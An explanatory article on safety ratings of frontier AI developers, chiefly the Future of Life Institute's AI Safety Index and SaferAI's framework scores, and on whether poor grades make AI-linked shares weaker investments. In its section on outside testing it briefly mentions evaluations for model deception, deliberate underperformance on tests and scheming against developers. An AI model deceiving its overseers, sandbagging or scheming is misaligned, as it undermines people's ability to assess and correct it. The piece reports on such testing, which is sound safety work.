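# Safety ratings of frontier AI developers, and whether poor safety practice makes AI-linked companies weaker investments

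## Frontier AI developers, the people who rate them, and who owns the shares

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their day. Training them takes enormous computing power, so only a few companies do it, most of them American or Chinese. Their models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid, and some researchers worry that people could lose control of the models. Several outside organisations therefore publish ratings of how well the companies manage these dangers.

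The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, grades nine developers. Five are American or American-owned: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) are Chinese, and Mistral is French. Investors can buy shares in some of these companies or their owners, which raises the question of whether a poor safety grade is a reason to avoid those shares.

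### What developers write down and what they promise

Most of the material raters use comes from the developers themselves, and it often includes the same few kinds of documents and promises.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Those companies include five of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Under OpenAI's framework, which is fairly typical, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a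 model until it has reduced the risk with safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests or acting harmfully. The "Critical" level covers, for instance, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for a model at this level while it is still being built, whether or not a release is planned.

Developers run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model has reached such a level. One common design is the uplift trial, which measures how much further people get on a hazardous task with the model's help than without it. According to METR, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. These tests are only informative if the testers try hard to draw out everything the model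 can do, because a weak attempt will make a dangerous model look harmless. Only seven of the twelve frameworks included a commitment to make that effort.

Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. In a typical finding, cited by METR, OpenAI reported that its o1-preview and o1-mini models could help experts plan how to produce a known biological threat, so it rated them "medium" risk on the scale it then used.

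A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if stated safeguards are not in place. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, eight set conditions for halting development and nine set conditions for halting release. The version of Meta's framework in that comparison committed the company to stop developing a model if it reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

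### Three ratings that are easy to confuse

A safety scorecard is a published rating of several developers against the same stated criteria. The people who compile it assess how well each company manages danger to anyone, including people who have never bought its products or shares. They do not consider whether the company makes money. They look at indicators, which are single items such as whether outsiders tested a model before release or whether employees have a safe way to report problems.

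Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings take the investor's point of view. The agencies that sell them mostly try to estimate how much of these kinds of risk a company faces and how much of it management has failed to manage. Some agencies do try to score a company's effect on the world, but the usual commercial rating counts a harm to the extent that it could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers for the company.

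A credit rating is narrower still, because it concerns only whether lenders will be repaid. According to a Hindustan Times (2026) report on Anthropic's debt, ratings below BBB- count as speculative, or "junk", because lenders see a greater risk that the borrower will not repay.

Suppose a criminal uses a developer's model to shut down a foreign hospital's computers, and no court makes the developer pay damages. Safety reviewers would have good reason to lower the developer's grade. An ESG analyst might lower its rating a little if customers seemed likely to object. A credit analyst would probably leave its credit rating unchanged, since the developer could repay its loans as well as before.

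Anthropic has the highest overall grade in the AI Safety Index but a speculative credit rating, BB+, from the agency KBRA. The bond investors in the Hindustan Times report are worried about some $900 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing, which a good safety framework does not help to fund. An investor who reads in a headline that an AI company is "poorly rated" needs to know which of these ratings the writer means.

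### How an investor can hold each developer

Until 2026, an investor who wanted a stake in a frontier developer had to buy shares in a much larger company that included one. That changed on 8 January, when Z.ai's shares began trading in Hong Kong, according to *Z.AI Aktie* (2026) on the German investor site AktienCheck.de. Z.ai's monthly return to the exchange, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), shows about 263 million listed shares and 225 million unlisted ones, so a little over half of the company's shares are listed. Anthropic followed on 19 November with the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

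An Anthropic share carries much less power than an ordinary one. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote either of them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Shareholders who want quick profits therefore cannot easily push the company to weaken its safety practices, but those who think these practices are getting worse can do little except sell.

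xAI reached the stock market by another route. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it on 2 February 2026 and then listed on Nasdaq in June, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceXAI Drops New Logo*. Musk has since folded xAI into the parent company and taken up the name SpaceXAI. It would be a mistake to treat the AI business as a sideline there. In its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public, SpaceX claimed a potential market of $28.5 trillion and attributed $26.5 trillion of it to AI.

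Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud are more ordinary cases because each is a unit of a big listed group. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) names Alphabet as Google's parent. Leung's November market report, *Hong Kong shares rally as major financial, chip stocks advance* (2026), includes Alibaba among the day's movers in Hong Kong.

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so the public can invest in it only through companies that own part of it. Microsoft's stake fell from 25 percent in June to 24 percent in September, Infobae reports. The Japanese investment group SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion and owns about 13 percent, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI also announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia,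 but did not give the size of their stakes.

| Developer | How the public can hold it, December 2026 | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own shares, Nasdaq (ANT) | The developer itself, with very little say over it |
| Z.ai | Its own shares, Hong Kong (2513) | The developer itself |
| Meta | Its own shares, Nasdaq (META) | A social media and advertising company that also trains models |
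| Google DeepMind | Alphabet shares, Nasdaq (GOOGL) | Search, advertising and cloud computing, with the laboratory inside |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba shares, Hong Kong (9988) | Online retail and cloud computing, with the developer inside |
| xAI | SpaceX shares, Nasdaq (SPCX) | Rockets, satellite internet and AI |
| OpenAI | Only through part-owners, chiefly Microsoft and SoftBank | A slice of about 24 percent (Microsoft) or 13 percent (SoftBank), mixed with everything else they own |
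| DeepSeek | No listed shares as of 2025 | Nothing directly: the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer backs it |
| Mistral | No listed shares as of 2025 | At most a sliver, through the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which bought about 11 percent in September 2025 |

The information on DeepSeek and Mistral dates from 2025, and an investor should check it before relying on it, because young AI companies have been going public quickly. Leung lists MiniMax, another Chinese developer, as trading in Hong Kong alongside Z.ai.

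Indirect investments differ a good deal in how much they expose shareholders to the developer. Microsoft earned about 11 percent of its revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this came to $10 billion, more than Microsoft earned from Xbox or from search and advertising. If a safety failure damaged OpenAI, Microsoft would suffer both as a part-owner and as a supplier, since OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion at the end of September. Most of Microsoft's business would continue regardless. SoftBank is more exposed. According to Observer, one of its loans, for $10 billion, is tied to the value of OpenAI's preferred shares, and a large fall in that value can oblige SoftBank to put up more collateral or repay early.

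The developers also share owners, which makes it hard to invest in the careful ones and avoid the careless ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) estimated, before the final price was known, that Amazon would hold about 14.7 percent of Anthropic after the offering and Alphabet about 13.7 percent. An Alphabet shareholder is therefore invested in both a leading developer that Alphabet owns outright and one of its competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Microsoft and Nvidia took part in the private share sale that accompanied Anthropic's offering. Many people also own these companies through index funds, without having chosen them. SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 index in July, and any fund that tracks the index has to own it.

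Of the three developers that received failing grades in the AI Safety Index (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral), only xAI belongs to a listed group. Very few companies are available for comparing the shares of well-graded and badly graded developers, and some have been listed for less than a year.

### From a grade to a share price

The argument that a low safety grade marks a weaker investment needs three separate claims to be true.

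Judging an investment by a developer's safety grade requires the grade to reflect what the developer does. Graders see mainly what companies publish or choose to tell them, so they may miss careful practices that a developer keeps private, or give credit for a published framework that it ignores. The Future of Life Institute itself warns that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It also attributes the ratings of the three Chinese developers largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own initiative.

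Safety practice also has to change what the company is worth. It can, if an accident leads to lawsuits, bans or the loss of large customers. But many of the harms that worry safety researchers would fall on other people. Economists call a harm an externality when the company that causes it doesn't pay for it, and an externality can be terrible for the world without reducing the company's profits. Caution also costs money, because a company that delays a model for more testing gives its competitors time to sell theirs.

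The last claim, the one people skip most often, is about the share price. Even if poor practice makes a company worth less, other investors may already know this, in which case the share price is already lower.

This is why "weaker investment" is ambiguous. It can mean a company that is worth less than it would be with better practice, or it can mean a share that will return less to the person who buys it today. A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. Say that a share in a developer will be worth $110 in a year if all goes well and $55 if the company has a serious accident. With careful practice the chance of an accident is 2 percent, and with careless practice it is 12 percent. The expected value of the share in a year is then:

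- careful: 0.98 × 110 + 0.02 × 55 = $108.90
- careless: 0.88 × 110 + 0.12 × 55 = $103.40

Investors who want a return of 10 percent will pay $99 a share today for the careful company (108.90 ÷ 1.10) and $94 for the careless one (103.40 ÷ 1.10). Carelessness makes the company worth $5 a share less, so it is a weaker investment in the first sense. It is not weaker in the second sense, because someone who buys it at $94 can expect the same 10 percent return as someone who buys the careful company at $99.

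The buyer loses out only if the price doesn't reflect the difference. If the careless company also sells for $99, the expected return drops to about 4.4 percent, and an investor who read and believed the safety ratings would have been right to avoid it.

The company with worse safety practice can instead have the higher expected return. Investors may demand a higher return for holding it, perhaps because an accident there would lower the value of their other shares, or because so many funds refuse to own it that the remaining buyers can insist on a lower price. If they want a 12 percent return, they will pay only about $92.30.

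## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into a grade

The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence sheets that the AI Safety Index's reviewers work from, so outsiders can partly check how well the index reflects what developers do. The latest edition appears to be Summer 2026, from July. No Winter 2026 edition had turned up by 4 December, but one may be close, since *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous winter's edition on 2 December.

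### From 37 indicators to a letter

Staff at the Institute first choose what to look at. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six groups, or domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): how the company tests its current flagship model for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders test it too.
- Current harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, along with user privacy, the marking of AI-generated content, past incidents and military use.
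- Safety frameworks (4): how well the company's written framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. These indicators come from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates such documents itself.
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
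- Information sharing (10): what the company publishes about its models and about incidents, which voluntary codes it has signed, and how it lobbies.

The staff chose companies based on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April 2026, and on whether they were still investing in new frontier models. They also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the staff kept it for one more edition because it was still investing heavily in research.

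The staff gathered evidence until 3 June. Most of it is public: system cards, research papers, company policies, interviews, press reports and benchmark results. On 20 April they also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, nearly half of it about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, while Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. For each domain, the staff then recorded their findings on a grading sheet, company by company.

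Seven outside experts grade from these sheets. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert grades only the domains in their field and gives every company one letter per domain. The experts don't grade indicators separately and decide for themselves how to weight them, but the sheets describe what each letter should mean. In risk assessment, an A requires state-of-the-art tests with independent review, a C means partial tests with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment.

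The letters become numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus takes off 0.3. The Institute averages the reviewers' numbers within each domain and then averages the six domains, which produced these results:

| Developer | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
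|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
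| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The text accompanying the table doesn't always match it. In one paragraph the Institute gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the company's score of 2.28 is below the 2.3 required for a C+, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives the grade as C. The Institute also writes that no company exceeds C- in existential safety, which is true but misleading, because the highest grade in the table is a D+.

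Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so an indicator can count for more in a domain that has fewer of them. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If a reviewer weighed the indicators within each domain equally, whistleblowing would make up an eighth of a company's score. Testing by outsiders before release, one of the six risk assessment indicators, would make up a thirty-sixth. An investor who worries mainly about a catastrophic accident might want outside testing to count for more than whistleblowing.

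### One indicator, from evidence to grade

When reviewers use the indicator on outside testing to grade a company, they consider how thorough the tests were, how much access the testers had, and how free the testers were from the company's influence, including whether they could publish their findings.

OpenAI's entry on the Institute's sheet concerns its GPT-5.5 model and lists five organisations that tested it:

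- Apollo Research looked for deception and for deliberate underperformance on tests.
- SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology.
- Irregular tested its hacking ability.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both biology and hacking.
- The UK AI Security Institute, also a government body, tested hacking.

OpenAI let testers use a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, whatever they conclude, and some decline the money. Testers can publish freely on tests they run after release, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish anything they learned before release. OpenAI also told the Institute that OpenAI staff were already using the model widely when the outside tests finished.

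Anthropic's entry, on Claude Opus 4.7, is much shorter. It lists one outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, which examined the model's hacking ability and looked for behaviour that its developers did not intend. The institute could read the model's full written reasoning when looking for unintended behaviour. It is allowed to publish after Anthropic has reviewed its text and possibly cut parts of it. The sheet has no information on whether Anthropic paid the institute or whether the testing finished before Anthropic's staff began using the model.

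On this evidence OpenAI did better, yet both companies have a C+ for risk assessment. The reviewers' comments may explain why. Two reviewers judged that OpenAI covers the widest range of risks, but the Institute criticised the company for how late its outside tests came. One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong tests of whether its models can do AI research alone or scheme against their developers, but Anthropic was also faulted for its "minimal external footprint". The Institute says OpenAI leads this domain, so its average must be slightly higher than Anthropic's, despite the shared letter grade.

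The Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't trace the evidence any further. The outside testing indicator probably had a small effect. If a reviewer weighted all six indicators equally, changing outside testing from an F to an A would raise the domain grade by 0.67 and the overall score by 0.11.

Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of its current model, and it has an F for risk assessment. Half a year earlier, its grade was a D+, and the Institute had praised the company for letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored.

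Two other indicators on the same sheet are blank for all nine companies, because none reported an independent review of its own safety evaluations or an uplift trial on the model under review. The missing uplift trials are partly due to timing. Anthropic ran two on Claude Opus 4.6, but it relied on other kinds of test for the next model, Opus 4.7, which is the one on the sheet. A developer's grade can therefore depend on which model is its newest when the staff collect evidence.

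### Checking the arithmetic

The published letter grades allow a rough check of the scores. Anthropic's six domain grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, compared with the 2.66 the Institute reports.

The difference comes from rounding down. If the reviewers' grades in a domain average 2.65, the table shows a C+ because a B- requires 2.7. Converting that C+ back into a number gives 2.3, which is 0.35 too low. Losses like this across six domains easily account for the missing 0.11. The same calculation also comes out too low for every other company, as expected if the letters are always rounded down. The table below also includes the scores from the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition.

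| Developer | Average of the published letters | Reported score, Summer 2026 | Reported score, Winter 2025 | Change since winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | 2.67 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 2.31 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | 2.08 | -0.07 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.10 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | 1.12 | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.98 | -0.11 |
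| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.17 | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | 1.02 | -0.55 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | not graded | |

Rounding down lowers the headline grades. If the Institute rounded to the nearest letter grade instead, Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would have a D, xAI and DeepSeek would have a D-, and only Mistral would fail.

An F covers a wider range of scores than any other letter, from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral has five Fs and a D-, and its overall score of 0.33 means that its six domain averages add up to about 2. The D- accounts for less than 1 of that, so the rest must come from domains where its average is an F. At least one reviewer must therefore have graded Mistral above an F in one of those domains.

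OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score slipped by only 0.03, from just above the 2.3 boundary to just below it. The Institute doesn't publish how many reviewers grade each domain. If there were five, three of them lowering OpenAI's grade by one step in one domain, say from B to B-, would be enough to cause the whole drop. A trading rule that sold a share whenever the developer's letter grade fell would have sold in response to this small change.

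### What changed between editions

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of the index and dates the first to November 2024. That edition covered six companies. By Winter 2025 the index covered eight companies and used 35 indicators. The Summer 2026 edition added Mistral and two indicators under current harms, one on serious safety incidents and how the company responded to them, and one on military use.

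The panel also changed, from eight reviewers in the Winter 2025 edition to seven in the summer. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley were no longer on it, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined. Because the grades depend so heavily on individual judgement, replacing a few reviewers could move a company's score by several hundredths of a point even if the company did nothing differently. The changes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all below a tenth of a point, which is too small to treat as evidence that their safety practices changed.

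Some domain grades changed even though the overall grades were stable. Anthropic fell from B to C+ in risk assessment and from A- to B+ in information sharing, but rose one step in each of the other four domains. Its grade for safety frameworks rose even though a reviewer blamed the company's retreat from its pause commitment for weakening frameworks across the industry.

Further down the table, the changes are too large to dismiss as noise, but they don't all show a change in conduct. In governance, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all fell from D to F, and Alibaba Cloud fell from D+ to D-. Four companies in two countries are unlikely to have all become much worse at handling whistleblowers within about seven months. More plausibly, reviewers became less generous towards companies that publish nothing on the subject. The Institute reports that its reviewers disagreed about several of the lower-ranked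 companies. Some found little to evaluate, and others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation.

Meta did more to earn its rise from sixth place to fourth. It published a fuller framework and a long safety report on its Muse Spark model, and it answered the survey, which it had not done in the winter. Still, the improvement is smaller than the change in rank suggests, because only 0.07 of a point separated fourth place from sixth in Winter 2025.

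### Can the reviewers tell carelessness from silence?

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that relying on companies' own disclosures is a significant limitation. It has to assume that their official reports are true, and it finds it hard to tell whether a company that discloses little has poor practices or just hasn't reported good ones. The index omits some important matters, such as how much a developer spends on protecting its models from theft, because companies rarely publish anything about them.

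Grades and disclosure go closely together. In Summer 2026, the five companies that replied to the survey ranked above the four that didn't. In Winter 2025, the five that replied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai) also ranked above the three that didn't (Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud). Between the two editions, xAI stopped replying and its score fell by 0.52 points, while Meta started replying and its score rose by 0.22.

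This has at least two possible explanations. Replying to the survey may raise a company's grade directly, because it gives the reviewers more to credit and is itself an indicator under information sharing. Companies with good practices may also be more willing to reply. Both are probably true to some extent. The survey can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek replied to neither survey and still lost more than xAI did.

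The current harms domain offers a partial check on the overall grades, because much of its evidence comes from benchmarks run by outsiders and public records of incidents, which companies control less than their own policy documents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in this domain too, so their overall lead doesn't rest on policy documents alone. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have a C- in the domain, well ahead of Meta's D-, although Meta scores well above them overall. Reviewers held Meta's record on children's safety against it, including a jury finding of $375 million.

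Reviewers described passing the current harms benchmarks as basic functionality, and the Institute believes benchmarks and documented incidents understate the harm AI products do. But an investor who cares about lawsuits may learn more from Meta's D- for current harms than from its D+ overall.

### The publisher and its panel

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. A company could refuse to sign the statement and still test its models carefully, and it could ignore the institute's survey without being reckless.

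The Institute leaves the scoring to outside experts, selected for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. This is a reasonable safeguard against staff setting the grades, but staff still choose the experts, indicators and evidence. Some of the experts also campaign, and a different panel might well have given higher grades. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth organisation that argues for AI regulation. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a comment for the Institute's website.

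Strict marking matters less to someone comparing companies than to someone who wants to know how safe any of them is, because the ranking stays the same if every company loses about the same amount. The greater danger is that the panel's concerns favour some companies over others. The existential safety domain is the obvious place to check for this. It makes up a sixth of the total, its best grade is a D+, and many investors will regard it as speculative.

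Including the existential safety domain lowers the leaders' grades but has little effect on how the companies rank. To estimate a company's score without it, we can multiply the overall score by six to get the sum of the domain averages, subtract the range of scores that the existential safety letter grade allows, and divide by five. Anthropic would then score between 2.85 and 2.93, a B-, and OpenAI between 2.40 and 2.48, a C+. Google DeepMind would still have a C. The nine companies would stay in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are only 0.01 apart, might change places.

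The panel's freedom to weigh indicators is harder to test. The Institute concedes that this discretion reduces consistency between reviewers, but defends it as letting experts emphasise what they consider most important. That is a fair reason to avoid a rigid formula, but it doesn't explain why readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. The Institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming reviewers. An investor could then tell whether a C was unanimous or the average of a B and a D.

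### Does the Index suit open models?

Mistral, which placed last, objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told reporters that his organisation had contacted Mistral about the survey many times without getting an answer.

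The objection is partly valid. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't watch how they use it, filter their requests or withdraw it after an accident. One indicator covers whether a company prevents customers from training the safeguards out of its models, which is much easier for a developer that sells access through its own servers than for one that lets people download the model.

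But most of what the reviewers look for applies to any developer. Mistral could publish a safety framework, set up a whistleblowing policy and test for dangerous capabilities before release. Testing is feasible for open models, and arguably matters more for them because their release can't be undone. OpenAI told the Institute that it deliberately trained its own open model, gpt-oss, to be better at dangerous biology and hacking tasks to see how bad the results could get, and then published the findings.

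Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also make open models, as NDTV notes, and all three outrank Mistral. (The article swaps the ranks of Z.ai, which came fifth, and DeepSeek, which came eighth.) The criteria may lower Mistral's score somewhat, but they can't explain why it came last.

### Chinese companies and Chinese law

American developers can get credit for a safety practice by publishing a policy, but Chinese companies have less reason to make voluntary promises because much of what they do about safety follows from state rules. Reviewers who looked only for promises would underrate these companies, so the Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. China's national rules require security assessments before deployment and labels on AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. Technical standards are officially voluntary,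 but regulators use them to judge whether a company has complied with the binding rules.

All three Chinese companies scored lower than in the winter, despite the guide. It could hardly have helped their grades in risk assessment, because China has no binding national rules that explicitly address the most extreme dangers of frontier models. In other areas, the reviewers seem to have given only limited credit for obeying the law. The Institute advises Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to go beyond what regulators ask and do safety research on their own initiative.

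That makes sense if the aim is to reward companies that take the lead. But an investor cares whether a safeguard exists and will last, so a legal duty backed by fines could matter more than a voluntary promise, which a company can withdraw when a competitor gets ahead.

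## Ratings of written safety policies, and what happened to the promises in them

SaferAI, the French non-profit whose indicators the AI Safety Index uses to assess safety frameworks, also publishes a rating that covers only those documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to the same twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared. In connection with a 2024 summit in Seoul, all twelve had promised to publish a framework, and all did. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) made the same promise but had published nothing by the time of the scoring. SaferAI leaves such companies out instead of giving them zero, so a developer can avoid a low score by not writing a framework.

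### How SaferAI turns a policy into a percentage

The researchers took their idea of a good framework largely from older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. They broke it down into 65 criteria in four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: whether the company justifies its choice of dangers to cover, looks for new ones, and works out step by step how each could lead to harm.
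- Risk analysis and evaluation: whether it states how much risk it will accept and sets thresholds for what a model can do and how well the safeguards must work.
- Risk treatment: how it will protect a model from theft, prevent misuse, keep the model itself from acting harmfully, and check that these measures still work.
- Risk governance: who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what auditors, the board and the public get to see.

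The second group rewards "if-then" promises with numbers in them. For example, a company could promise that once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, fewer than one in a hundred attempts to trick it into helping will succeed. None of the twelve companies has set a limit like this.

Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A bare mention gets 10, and a structured approach with important gaps gets 50. A commitment worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will". One researcher scores the first three groups of criteria, another scores governance, and two others check the results. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores and the passages it relied on, so readers can challenge individual scores. They can't do this with the AI Safety Index, because the grades behind it are confidential.

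The comparison with aviation may be too demanding. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers' practices often fit badly with established risk management, but also that there is little scientific consensus about frontier AI. Some low scores probably reflect missing science. A company that copied the best-scoring developer on each criterion would get 75 percent for governance, where it can borrow practices from banks and power stations, but only 28 percent for risk analysis and evaluation.

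### What a sentence about risk is worth

SaferAI wants each company to state the most risk it will accept, combining the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

The weights needed to follow OpenAI's score appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an evidence sheet for the July 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index with the same structure as SaferAI's rating:

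1. OpenAI gets 50 percent for describing its risk tolerance in words, 10 percent for partly putting it into numbers, and 0 for a full numerical statement. The three count equally, so the average is 20 percent.
2. This average makes up 80 percent of the score for setting a risk tolerance. The other 20 percent is for explaining how the company arrived at it, where OpenAI gets 0. The result is 0.8 × 20 = 16 percent.
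3. Setting a risk tolerance makes up 35 percent of risk analysis and evaluation, so it adds 0.35 × 16 = 5.6 points to OpenAI's score for that group.
4. The group is a quarter of the total, so OpenAI gains 1.4 points overall.

With full marks on the three criteria in the first step, OpenAI would gain 7 points instead of 1.4. That would lift its overall score from 33 to about 39 percent, well ahead of Anthropic, even if it ran no new tests and added no safeguards. Written limits have some value, because outsiders can tell that a company has relaxed a limit only if it stated one. But SaferAI is scoring whether commitments exist, and its researchers acknowledge that a company could score well with thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model, or with promises it doesn't keep. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card despite promising to share test results.

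SaferAI also helped one of the companies it rated, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came third of the twelve, with 24 percent. SaferAI discloses its role, and readers can check its published reasoning for favouritism, but an investor should still give G42's score less weight.

### Three rounds of scores

SaferAI released its first ratings, on a five-point scale, in October 2024. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which introduced them, reported that no company came close to 4, the score SaferAI considers strong. xAI did worst, according to Chow's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. SaferAI's second round, in July 2025, used the 65 criteria and percentages, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The newest scores found are in a March 2026 revision of the paper by Stelling and colleagues,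 and no July 2026 round was found.

| Developer | SaferAI, July 2025 | SaferAI, March 2026 | AI Safety Index, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 2.64 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 2.10 |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | 1.06 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 1.76 |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | 1.23 |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. The lower scores may reflect a change in method rather than worse policies. In the first round, SaferAI counted all public documents, including research papers and system cards, but it now counts only frameworks. A company that publishes plenty of research but makes few firm promises would score lower as a result.

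Differences of a point or two mean little. Stelling and colleagues give G42's governance score as 38 percent in their results and 42 percent in their discussion. An error of that size would change an overall score by one point, which is the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Scores also depend on the standard used, so a low percentage isn't a failing grade. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Meta 48 percent in an earlier exercise that compared company policies with a list of practices from the British government.

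### How far the ratings agree

The Future of Life Institute described SaferAI's July 2025 results as similar to those of its own Index from the same month. Both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. But among the five companies both rated, SaferAI ranked Meta third and the Index ranked it last.

Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement, from 1 for identical orders to -1 for exactly reversed ones. Meta's rank differs by two places between the two orders, and Google DeepMind's and xAI's ranks differ by one place each. The squares of these differences sum to 6, so the correlation is 1 - (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.7.

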